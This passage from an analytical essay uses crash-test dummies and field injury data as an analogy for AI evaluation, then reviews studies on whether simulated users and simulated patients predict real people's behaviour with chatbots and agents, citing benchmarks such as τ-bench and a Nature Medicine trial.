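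These estimates depend heavily on guesses about missing data. The change in speed, probably the best single measure of how violent a crash was, was missing in 47% of cases, and height and BMI in 35%. Craig and colleagues filled each gap with a value from another case, repeated this ten times and combined the results. Otherwise they would have had to drop about 68% of the people. The approach is sensible, but it assumes that the missing values resemble the recorded ones within each group of cases, which they say cannot be tested.

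An earlier version of the study, published in 2023, accidentally left out everyone with no head injury when estimating the odds of a moderate one, so it compared people with moderate head injuries only with people who had slight ones. It made the same mistake for every other part of the body. In its results, women had higher odds of injury about as often as men did. After the authors corrected the error and made some other changes, the results shifted toward higher odds for women. Good records had been available, but the mistake in the analysis hid much of the pattern.

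### How much of the gap comes from the cars?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, argues that vehicles and crash types explain much of the gap in injury risk between women and men. *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women* (IIHS, 2021) describes a study of crashes between 1998 and 2015 by IIHS researchers Matthew Brumbelow and Jessica Jermakian. In their first analysis of frontal crashes, women's odds of a moderate injury, such as a concussion, were about three times men's, and their odds of a serious injury, such as a collapsed lung, were about double.

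But men and women were often in different vehicles. About 70% of the women crashed in cars, compared with 60% of the men. More than 20% of the men crashed in pickups, compared with fewer than 5% of the women. Within the same type of vehicle, men also tended to have heavier ones, which give more protection in a collision. In a separate analysis of fatal crashes, the researchers found that when one vehicle hit the side or back of another, men were more likely to be driving the striking vehicle, which is the safer one to be in.

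Brumbelow and Jermakian then kept only "compatible" frontal crashes, in which a front airbag deployed and a difference in size between vehicles would have mattered little. Most of the gap in serious injuries between women and men disappeared. Craig and colleagues quote an odds ratio of 0.98 from the study, which means nearly equal odds, while IIHS says women were still a bit more likely to be seriously hurt. Women remained about twice as likely to have a moderate injury, and more than 2.5 times as likely to have a moderate leg injury. There were too few side crashes to repeat the analysis for them.

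IIHS concludes that crash testing has helped women as much as men. It has a stake in that conclusion because it runs its own crash-testing program, but its evidence deserves to be taken seriously. Cars with good IIHS ratings reduced most injuries about equally for both sexes, and reduced some injuries more for women.

Whether the vehicle explanation counts against the critics of dummies depends on the question. An estimate of how often women get hurt should include the effect of driving smaller cars, but a test of whether a dummy misrepresents women's bodies should exclude it. On the second question, Brumbelow and Jermakian's estimates are probably more accurate than the raw figures or the larger estimates from 2019, which did not account for the other vehicle.

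Their results also agree with those of Craig and colleagues more than the public argument suggests. Both studies find little reliable difference between women and men in serious injuries in frontal crashes once they account for the vehicles, but a clear difference in moderate injuries. Both find this gap in the legs. In the 2026 study, women's odds of at least a moderate injury in a frontal crash were 1.62 times men's for the whole leg, including the hip, and 2.28 times men's for the foot and ankle.

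The US star ratings could not have revealed a problem with ankles, because their formula for frontal crashes leaves out the lower leg and foot. A carmaker could therefore earn five stars without doing anything to protect men's or women's ankles. A better female dummy would not change that unless NHTSA also scored its ankle readings.

### Why deaths need separate treatment

The fatality gap was once substantial and has narrowed sharply. Consumer Reports' *Crash Test Bias* includes the commonly quoted figure that a woman in the front seat is 17% more likely than a man to die in a comparable crash. The figure comes from *Injury Vulnerability and Effectiveness of Occupant Protection Technologies* (Kahane, 2013), an NHTSA report whose data went back to cars of the 1960s. Of the vehicles, 78% had no airbags.

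*Female Crash Fatality Risk Relative to Males for Similar Physical Impacts* (Noh, Atwood and colleagues, 2022) updated the estimate with 255,566 vehicles from fatal crashes between 1975 and 2019. Each had a driver and a front passenger, at least one of whom died. Comparing two people in the same car removes most differences between crashes. For example, suppose that 110 female drivers die for every 100 male passengers beside them, while 100 male drivers die for every 100 male passengers beside them. Male passengers provide a common baseline for crash severity, so women's relative risk as drivers is 1.10.

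| Model years | Women's extra risk of death, relative to men |
|---|---|
| 1960–2009 | 18.3% (± 1.2 points) |
| 2010–2020 | 6.3% (± 5.4 points) |
| 2015–2020 | 2.9% (± 9.8 points) |

The decline between the first two rows is well supported. The last figure is much less informative than it looks, because it is compatible with women's risk being 7% lower than men's or 13% higher. Noh and colleagues warn that a statistically nonsignificant result is not evidence that the true difference is zero.

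An average over all ages can also hide a difference among young people. Abrams and Bass (2024), in *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes*, estimated that in passenger-car crashes between 2010 and 2020, a 25-year-old woman was 11.7% more likely to die than a man of the same age (4.0% to 20.7%). Those are the years of the crashes, so many of the cars were older. Noh and colleagues found that among drivers over 65, women were at lower risk than men.

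Craig and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths between women and men. For all crashes except rollovers, they estimated lower odds for women, with an odds ratio of 0.89 (0.75 to 1.05). The choice of crashes explains some of the disagreement. When they limited their data to vehicles like those Noh and colleagues had used, with two people in front and at least one death, the ratio rose to 1.12, which was still not significant.

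The small female dummy entered the tests during the same years and may have contributed to the decline. But carmakers were also adding better airbags, belts that tighten at the start of a crash and belts that give way slightly to limit the force on the chest. The effects of these changes are hard to separate from the dummy's in crash records from the period, especially since the tests encouraged some of the changes.

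The reverse inference is also weak. NHTSA claimed in the headline of its press release that the 2026 study affirmed the need for a female dummy, but Craig and colleagues say they did not try to identify causes or solutions. Women's ankles might break more often because of their bones, the way their feet reach the pedals, or something else. The records show that something is wrong and roughly where, but finding out why takes experiments.

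### The new female dummy

NHTSA's main response is THOR-05F (Test Device for Human Occupant Restraint, 5th percentile female), a frontal-crash dummy that represents a small woman. Engineers based its shape and responses on women's bodies where they had the data. NHTSA and Humanetics built three prototypes between 2015 and 2018.

The first design survived front-seat tests but was badly damaged in a rear-seat test at 35 mph (56 km/h) using a belt without modern force-limiting features. Its ribs bent permanently, sensors broke and data were lost. Between 2022 and 2024, engineers changed the chest's materials, shape and sensor positions, and the new version came through the same test without major damage.

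The tougher chest lost little biofidelity. Its score rose from 1.4 to 1.5 (lower is better), compared with 4.3 for the small Hybrid III. NHTSA then ran 570 tests across several laboratories, and the variation in every main measurement stayed below 10%.

In November 2025, NHTSA released the design so that manufacturers could build the dummy and carmakers could try it. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Design* (2025) says the dummy has more than 150 sensors and takes three times as many injury measurements as current dummies. The department would consider using it in legal tests and star ratings only after publishing a final rule.

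NHTSA does not appear to have issued such a rule by December 2026. Humanetics' *The Turning Point for Inclusive Automotive Safety* reports that NHTSA hoped to finish the rulemaking by 2027 or 2028. That may be optimistic, because NHTSA proposed adding the corresponding male dummy, THOR-50M, to its regulations in 2023 and was still considering the comments in early 2026. It has also proposed a new timetable for its ratings program that runs to 2035, and took comments on it until October 2026.

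NHTSA's 2026 report lists the dummy's injury criteria and seating procedures as unfinished. Until the dummy has its own risk curves, nobody can convert a reading from its chest into a woman's risk of a broken rib. The companion dummy for side crashes, WorldSID-05F, is further behind. Its chest was not humanlike enough, its pelvic bones did not stay in place, and the first replacement parts broke.

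THOR-05F still represents a very small woman. It should improve on the scaled-down male dummy, particularly for women of about its size, but official tests will still have no dummy that represents an average-sized woman. Consumer Reports welcomed the new design and asked NHTSA to adopt it, but said that older people and children also need better representation. Testing with more dummies costs more, and some people's bodies will never match any of them, so it is important to have another way of noticing when a missing body type matters.

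### What made the gap detectable

Researchers could find the gap because the crash database recorded what happened to people, regardless of how their cars had scored in tests with dummies. It included uninjured people, who were needed to calculate the odds of injury, and it recorded sex, age and size. An average over all occupants would have hidden the difference, just as the average fatality risk hides opposite patterns in young and old drivers.

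Such a record can also show that a test measures nothing useful. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests*, NHTSA has proposed dropping a ratings test for people sitting too close to side airbags, partly because its results had not correlated with real injuries.

Field data have gaps too. Whiplash, which Svensson calls the most common and costly disabling injury among vehicle occupants, usually counts as minor on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. A study that starts at moderate injuries, like that of Craig and colleagues, therefore misses most of it. Data on small groups and new products are also scarce. Noh and colleagues had too few crashes of recent cars to say much about them, and many more people will be hurt before there are enough.

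Detecting a problem also does not guarantee a quick response. Forman told Consumer Reports that many earlier studies had found the same trends, yet women's higher injury rates have still not led to a new dummy in the official tests.

An AI developer's equivalent of the crash database would be a record of what happened to real users after their conversations, with enough information to compare groups. Chat logs alone would not be enough, because they record what a person typed but seldom whether that person later got help, lost money or came to harm. Running more conversations with the same simulated users could not fill that gap, just as crashing more cars with the same dummy would not have revealed the injuries to women's ankles.

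## Do simulated users behave like real users?

The most direct way to check a simulated user is to compare it with real people who do the same tasks with the same agent being tested. Zhou and colleagues did this with 451 people and 31 simulators on the 165 customer-service tasks of τ-bench. Most of the simulators were politer than the people, volunteered more information and complained less when the agent made a mistake, and the agent usually succeeded more often with them. However, research on newer models found that several of them, when simulating users, dispute what an assistant tells them more often than people do.

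### People and models on the same tasks

Zhou and colleagues recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant read the instruction a simulator would have received, then typed messages to an agent running on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. This also let the researchers measure how much people differ from one another, since a simulator can't realistically be expected to match people more closely than they match each other.

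The researchers used GPT-5 to screen the human conversations and kept only those in which the participant made a reasonable effort to follow the instructions. This removes spam, but it may also remove some of the carelessness real customers show, in which case the true gap is larger than reported.

The comparison covers four dimensions of behavior, each with several measures:

- **Communication style:** how long, how polite and how varied the user's messages are.
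- **Information pattern:** how much the user writes in the first two messages, and how many order numbers, email addresses and similar details each message contains.
- **Clarification:** how often the user expresses doubt or certainty, asks questions, or challenges what the agent has said.
- **Error reaction:** how often the user shows emotion, accuses the agent or switches to a different request.

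For each measure, the researchers calculated a Dice score, which is 100 when the simulator's average equals the human average:

Dice = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

M is the simulator's value and H is the value for people. For example, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 6.7. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 47.6. The score doesn't show the direction of the error, so a simulator that is polite half as often as people gets the same 66.7 as one that is polite twice as often. It also compares averages, so a simulator could do well on politeness by making every customer moderately polite, even though real customers range from courteous to rude.

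The measures are rough. A program counts words and patterns, so a customer who writes "instead" for any reason may count as having changed strategy. The error-reaction measures are the weakest because they cover all of a user's messages, whether or not the agent had just made an error.

The User-Sim Index is the plain average of six numbers: the four dimension scores, a score for how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's, and 100 minus the calibration error in percentage points. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The groups of people, compared with one another, scored 92.7.

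| User | Communication style | Calibration error (points) | User-Sim Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 11.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 14.0 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 10.1 | 61.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 8.1 | 60.3 |

The index is convenient but could lead a developer to choose the wrong simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lower scores because its writing is so unlike a person's, but its calibration error is as small as that of a new group of people. It may therefore be better than DeepSeek-V3.1 for estimating how often an agent succeeds.

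### Easy customers

In one task, the user has to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same facts in full sentences, explained that it did not remember the order number, and later thanked the agent for its help. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the person took eight and revealed details only when the agent asked.

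In an airline task, the agent and the customer were confused about which reservation to change. The person playing the customer replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologized, asked the agent to help find the right booking, and told it to add three bags to the booking the agent had just found, even though the agent had pointed out that this was a different trip. A blunt refusal gives the agent a chance to notice its mistake, while a simulated user that approves the change may let the mistake through.

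Zhou and colleagues report that the agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human users. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8% of tasks. This makes sense if much of the difficulty of customer service is getting information from people who are vague or impatient.

The simulators erred in different directions. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate, and sometimes did so theatrically, as when it wrote that it was "crossing my fingers" that an email address would work. Success rates were lower with the four models fine-tuned to act like people than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions rather than to greater realism, so a low success rate alone does not show that a simulator is lifelike.

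Comparing overall success rates can also hide errors, so the index includes calibration error. Zhou and colleagues adapted this measure from Seshadri and colleagues, sorting the tasks into five groups by how often the agent succeeded across all the simulators.

Suppose an agent is tested on three equal-sized groups of tasks. It succeeds on 90%, 60% and 20% of them with simulated users, and on 70%, 40% and 40% with real users. The gap is 20 points in every group, so the calibration error is 20 points. But the averages, 56.7% and 50%, differ by less than 7 points, because the simulated users make most tasks too easy and the hardest ones too hard, and these errors partly cancel. A developer who relied on the simulated users would spend time on the hardest tasks and overlook failures in the others.

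Twenty-nine of the 31 simulators had calibration errors between 8 and 20 points. Two groups of people differ by about 8 points, so many simulators are only a few points worse than a second group of people would be. Unrealistic behavior therefore distorts success rates less than the gap in style might suggest, at least with this agent and these tasks.

The participants were also playing a part, and none of them stood to lose money. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) avoids this problem by using 2,790 real sales conversations with known purchase outcomes. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. The simulation was least accurate for people who decided not to buy. Such a test would make a high-pressure agent look less harmful than it is, because the simulated customers would keep talking when real ones would leave.

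The gap also appears outside customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and found a large difference.

### Generous ratings

Some evaluators also ask a simulated user how good the conversation was. Zhou and colleagues had models fill in the same survey as the participants, about the same conversations. GPT-5.1, whose ratings were about as accurate as the average simulator's, rated the agent 1.11 points higher than participants did for human-likeness on a three-point scale, and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use it again on a five-point scale. Its ratings were slightly stricter than the participants' on whether the agent had completed the task.

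*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulated user that asked for image files and called the result "perfect", even though the agent only gave instructions for making them. A developer relying on that feedback could not tell an agent that did the work from one that only explained how to do it.

Replacing the ratings with an automatic rule does not solve the problem. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's rule had failed, and a failure or only a partial success in a third of those it had passed. Both judgments are incomplete, since a customer cannot see whether the refund went to the correct card, and the rule does not measure whether the customer left satisfied.

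### Newer simulators argue more, and about different things

The finding that simulated users rarely push back comes from tests of models released by early 2026, in which the user wanted something from a shop or an airline. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested newer models on ordinary chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real people's chats with ChatGPT. Huang selected moments when the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed, had a simulator write the user's next message, and compared it with what the real user had written.

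| User | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

(The Claude figures come from about 200 of the conversations, in which real users pushed back at similar rates.)

Only Haiku pushed back less than real users did. Oddly, Luna was as likely to object when the assistant agreed with it as when the assistant disagreed. Its objections depended more on whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, Luna disputed 21% of the positions that a judge model considered correct and 49% of those the judge considered incorrect. Real users disputed the two groups at similar rates, 19% and 24%.

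In one conversation, the user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed in part. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, supposedly playing that user, explained why it was wrong. Huang compares Luna's reply to an expert checking facts, whereas a real user holds on to a position.

This matters for tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. These tests often have a simulated user disagree with the model to see whether it gives in. If the simulated user objects mainly when the model is wrong, giving in is often the right response, and the test measures how well the model corrects its errors. Giving in is more dangerous when the user is mistaken and insistent, and Luna simulates such users poorly.

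The result for Luna is less certain than it appears in the table. When challenged, Luna often said that the assistant had misunderstood the request, but in about half of a sample of these replies it was really insisting on its position. Counting those as pushback narrows the difference between Luna and real users, though it does not change the pattern for correct and incorrect positions. Huang also used language models to label the messages, and the main difference nearly disappeared with one alternative judge. Still, simulators vary so much that a finding about one is weak evidence about others.

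### Why a better assistant is not reliably a better user

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, only OpenAI's models imitated people better as they became more capable, improving from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while its far stronger successor Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0, and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) suggests why further training as an assistant can make a model more capable but worse at simulating users. Developers train assistants to give complete, well-organized answers and to go along with the other party's suggestions, whereas users tend to write as little as possible, leave things out and stick to an aim.

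Experiments by Naous and colleagues support this. In one, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A real user who needed the answer could not give it. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role in only 39% of these conversations and otherwise began answering its own question, while the smaller GPT-4o mini stayed in role in 80%. In another experiment, models fine-tuned on real users' messages matched people's wording better when the starting point was a raw language model than when it was one already trained as an assistant.

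This is probably not the whole explanation, since it does not account for why OpenAI's models improved. It still suggests that stronger assistants alone will not produce realistic simulated users.

### Attempts to make simulated users more realistic

The easiest remedy to try is a better prompt. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, ask questions, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, this reduced the share of polite messages from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points. The User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Fixing the known faults one by one evidently can create new ones, though one prompt tested on 50 tasks does not prove that prompting can't work.

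*AutoSim* (2026) reports a similar limit for simulated users of a search system, who wrote 37.5 words per message while real users wrote 12.8. Shorter instructions and examples of real messages changed the averages, but a program trained to tell real sessions from simulated ones still did so easily. Only changing the model's weights closed the gap between simulated and real users.

UserLM is the best-known attempt to simulate users by fine-tuning. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize what the user wanted in each of about 384,000 WildChat conversations. They then trained a model to use that summary and the conversation so far to write the user's next message or end the conversation. The larger version, UserLM-8B, has only eight billion parameters. It varied its opening messages about as much as people do and recognized the end of a conversation far better than assistants prompted to play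 users, which tended to keep chatting. A detector of AI-written text gave its messages an average 80% chance of being human-written, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's.

The researchers then used UserLM-8B to bring math and programming problems to a GPT-4o assistant. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic, but no people attempted the same 65 problems, so we don't know which score is closer to what real users would produce. UserLM also often added requirements that were not in the original problem, such as a particular function name, and these may have caused some of the assistant's failures.

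On τ-bench, which has human users for comparison, UserLM-8B scored only 62.0. It put 4.8 identifiers in each message, compared with 2.6 for people. This may be because it was trained to act on a one-sentence summary of a goal, while a τ-bench customer has to keep track of a page of names, order numbers and conditions.

*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unmodified model a description of an actual person. The researchers extracted 7,275 profiles from WildChat. Each profile lists up to 15 of the person's habits, such as using "hmm" to show hesitation, and each habit is written as a command with examples from the person's messages. GPT-4o played the user in 600 of the original conversations, with and without the profile, and a judge model decided whether the simulated user matched the real one on five dimensions. The match rate was 24.2% without the profile and 45.3% with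 it.

One of the five dimensions, technical knowledge, matched 93% of the time in both conditions. Across the other four, which cover style and manner, the match rate rose from about 7% to 33% with a detailed profile. This is a large improvement, but two-thirds of those comparisons still failed.

The most useful finding for people who write personas is that models exaggerate emotional instructions, each in its own way. Zhu and colleagues observed this with τ-bench directions such as "You are extremely distraught". Llama 3 wrote sobbing into its messages as stage directions, while GPT-4o wrote only that it was really upset. GPT-5-mini's messages grew from 514 to 1,218 characters. When the researchers removed such directions from the shop tasks, the agent's average success rate rose from 61.4% to 68.4%. A safety evaluator who describes a user as desperate may therefore be testing how the model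 responds to exaggerated distress, and the degree of exaggeration will depend on which model plays the user.

After the directions were removed, adding real people's profiles lowered the agent's success by an average of 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on shop tasks. Terse profiles left out necessary details, and in one case the agent read "GIMME A REFUND PLS" as a request to cancel a booking. But the change ranged from a gain of 7.3 points to a loss of 15.5, depending on the simulator, and there were only 50 airline tasks. The profiles made the test somewhat harder, but Zhu and colleagues did not run the tasks with people, so they did not show that the profiles made it more accurate.

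These remedies mostly aim to make simulated users sound like real ones, which is a poor guide to whether they match real users in other ways. *UXBench Pro* (2026) found that retrieving relevant material for the simulator made its wording more like real users' for 11 of 12 models. Retrieval improved the match to users' feedback for only three of the ten models with complete results. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, reused 483 of the human conversations from the τ-bench study to compare several methods, including UserLM and RealUserSim. The methods that wrote most like people were often not the ones that reproduced the agent's successes and failures. Their own method, which derives persona instructions from recorded conversations, reproduced outcomes better than other persona methods. Developers have an interest in their own method doing well, but judging simulators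 by outcomes seems right, because a safety test is meant to predict them.

### Where simulation has held up

Some of the evidence is favorable. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) measures how often chatbots act like people, for example by expressing feelings or claiming to have a body. Such behavior is a safety concern because people may trust the chatbot too much or become attached to it. Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each tested model. Three judge models checked the tested model's messages for 13 human-like behaviors, and a word count tracked a fourteenth, the use of first-person pronouns.

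The researchers then checked the test against 1,101 people. They prompted one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to show many of these behaviors and another to show few, and confirmed the difference with the simulated test. Each participant talked to one of the versions for 10 to 20 minutes. On average, participants rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. They also described the first version in more human terms when they wrote about it afterward.

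People who used the two models perceived the difference that the simulated test had found between them. Few simulated tests can show this kind of predictive validity. But the researchers had deliberately made the models very different, so the result does not show that the test can rank ordinary models that differ slightly. The experiment also did not establish that real users would draw out each behavior as often as the simulated user did, or that a chatbot with a higher score does more harm. The broad categories of behavior stayed in the same order when the researchers changed the simulated user's model and persona, which is evidence of reliability.

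*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tries to simulate particular individuals. An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They also answered surveys, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 receives a person's interview and some of their survey answers and predicts the rest.

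On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, these simulations matched the person's own answer 72.8% of the time. People who retook the survey two weeks later repeated their earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so the simulations came fairly close to the practical limit. Simulations given only a person's age, sex, race and similar facts reached 60.4%, hardly better than the 59.3% from always choosing the most common answer. Personas in safety evaluations often contain little more than such facts, so they may be just as poor at predicting what a particular person would say.

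An earlier version of this study reported that agents built from interviews reproduce people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves do when retested, a figure that is often repeated, including in *Conditional Endorsement* (2026). The figure needs a baseline, because always choosing the most common answer would score 75% by the same calculation on the newer data, compared with 87% for agents built from interviews alone.

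The simulations were much worse at predicting what people do. Adding interviews and surveys did not improve predictions in the economic games, and no prompted simulation predicted people's choices better than the average choice did. The simulated players came closer to maximizing their earnings than real players did. In the five experiments, the simulations were good at predicting which effects would be larger, but they exaggerated the size of the effects by a median factor of 4.9, even with the full interviews and surveys. An evaluator who used them to estimate how strongly manipulative messages affect people could rank the messages correctly but badly misjudge how dangerous they are.

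Park and colleagues validated their simulated people's answers to fixed questions, mostly about attitudes the real people already held. The simulated people did not have to talk to a chatbot, decide how much to tell it, or react when it was wrong. The simulated customers on τ-bench differed most from real ones in these behaviors.

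## Do simulated patients predict what happens to real people seeking help?

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) found little sign that simulated patients predict what happens to real people. In the randomized study, 1,298 people in the UK tried to work out what to do about a medical problem, most of them with a chatbot's help. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patients. The simulated patients did better than the people, and their results poorly predicted which problems people would get wrong. Other research on simulated patients, including tests for suicide risk and delusions, has mostly checked whether clinicians find them realistic, rather than whether they predict how real people fare.

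### Ten medical problems

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache during a night out. They revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the agreed answers, listed the conditions that each patient should consider.

Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose an option and named the conditions behind their choice. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

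When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the best action about as often as the chatbot users and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

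Information was lost first in the conversations, where the models often lacked facts that the full scenario would have given them and mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases. More was lost afterward, when participants left the relevant condition out of their final answers about half the time or more.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, participants left information the model needed out of their first message, and only seven of those participants supplied more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several people mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The models also mixed relevant suggestions with irrelevant ones. They named 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were relevant. Participants' final lists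 were only slightly more accurate, at 39%.

### What a slope near zero means

In the simulated version, Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play every patient. They told it that it had no medical knowledge, should use everyday language and must not invent symptoms. It discussed each scenario ten times with each of the three chatbots, for 300 conversations in all. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the best action in 57.3%. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, so the simulation reproduced some of the loss of information in conversation, but much less than occurred with people.

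An evaluator might hope to correct for this by subtracting 26 points or so from every simulated result. That would work only if the gap were about the same in every scenario. To check how well one set of results predicted the other, Bean and colleagues fitted a line for each chatbot across the ten scenarios:

human accuracy = a + b · simulated accuracy

If the slope b is 1, a scenario that is 10 points easier for simulated patients is also 10 points easier for people. If b is 0, the simulated result doesn't help predict the human result, and the best prediction for every scenario is the human average.

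| Chatbot | Slope for the best action | Slope for relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

For example, simulated patients using GPT-4o might name a relevant condition 90% of the time in one scenario and 30% in another. The fitted line predicts that real people's success rates in those scenarios will differ by less than one percentage point. A developer looking for the scenarios in which patients most need help would do about as well choosing at random as using the simulation.

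The slopes for the best action are somewhat more encouraging than they look. Simulated accuracy was either 0% or 100% in 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, because either all ten simulated patients chose the best action or none did. Human accuracy varied less, which alone would keep the slope below 1. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the human spread to the simulated spread. If human results were half as spread out as simulated ones, a slope of 0.33 would mean a correlation of 0.66, which would be useful for ranking scenarios. The slope of −0.01 for conditions would still mean almost no correlation. But with only ten scenarios, the margins of error are wide enough that a weak relationship could exist for conditions too.

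The all-or-nothing results matter because people describe the same illness in different ways. In a scenario about a bleed around the brain, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told one of them to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. A simulated patient that describes the case in much the same way every time may get only one of these answers and never reveal the other.

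The study used chatbots from 2024, and current models may be better at asking patients for missing details. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better too. They also tested only one simulator with one prompt, and added the simulations after registering their plan for the study.

The human participants were also role-playing. Someone with real abdominal pain knows where it hurts and has a strong reason to mention it, while a participant paid £2.25 has to find that detail in a page of text. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), another study of role-played medical conversations, warns that low stakes may also dampen participants' emotional responses. The 34.5% therefore doesn't estimate how often sick people using a chatbot identify their illness, but it does show that GPT-4o was a poor substitute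 for people given the same scenarios.

### Patients with every symptom

Simulated psychiatric patients also vary too little. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 models fill in clinical questionnaires while role-playing people with a stated severity of illness. One questionnaire, the PHQ-9, scores how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day).

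Two people can reach the same total score with different symptoms, one with insomnia and loss of interest, another with feelings of worthlessness and poor concentration. The researchers therefore compared respondents with equal totals by adding up the differences between their answers to each question. With three questions, for example, answers of 3, 3, 0 and 2, 2, 2 both total 6 but differ by 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. By this measure, real respondents varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as simulated patients, depending on the model and questionnaire.

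The typical simulated patient had nearly every symptom to a middling degree. On PHQ-9 forms with totals from 15 to 24, real people answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the questions, and models to no more than 4.5%. Models also exaggerated mild illness, since those told that they were mildly depressed gave a median total of 12, which counts as moderate.

Evaluators use simulated patients to test chatbots that conduct psychiatric assessments. If the patient has every symptom, a chatbot that tends to assume symptoms are present will seldom be wrong, so the test will miss this fault. Giving the model a real person's pattern of symptoms and having it supply only the wording worked best, restoring half to two-thirds of the missing variation in interviews.

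*The Average Patient* also offers some support for using human role-players as a reference sample. It drew on an experiment in which 39 uninjured students pretended to be suffering after an injury to get a tuition discount. They answered "not at all" 90% as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores, a difference that could be due to chance. No model playing an injured student gave that answer more than 37% as often. The people were evidently better at faking an illness than the models were, although the groups were small and filling in a form is easier than holding a conversation.

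Some developers try to make simulated patients communicate worse. *VeriSim* (2026) adds "noise" to what the patient tells medical models, and their accuracy falls, as Bean and colleagues would predict. Meditron-70B's accuracy, for instance, fell from 78.4% to 62.8%. Human evaluators rated the simulated patients 4.05 out of 5 for realism, but that rating can't show whether the noise removes the same information that real patients leave out, or as much of it.

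### Testing chatbots with psychiatric profiles

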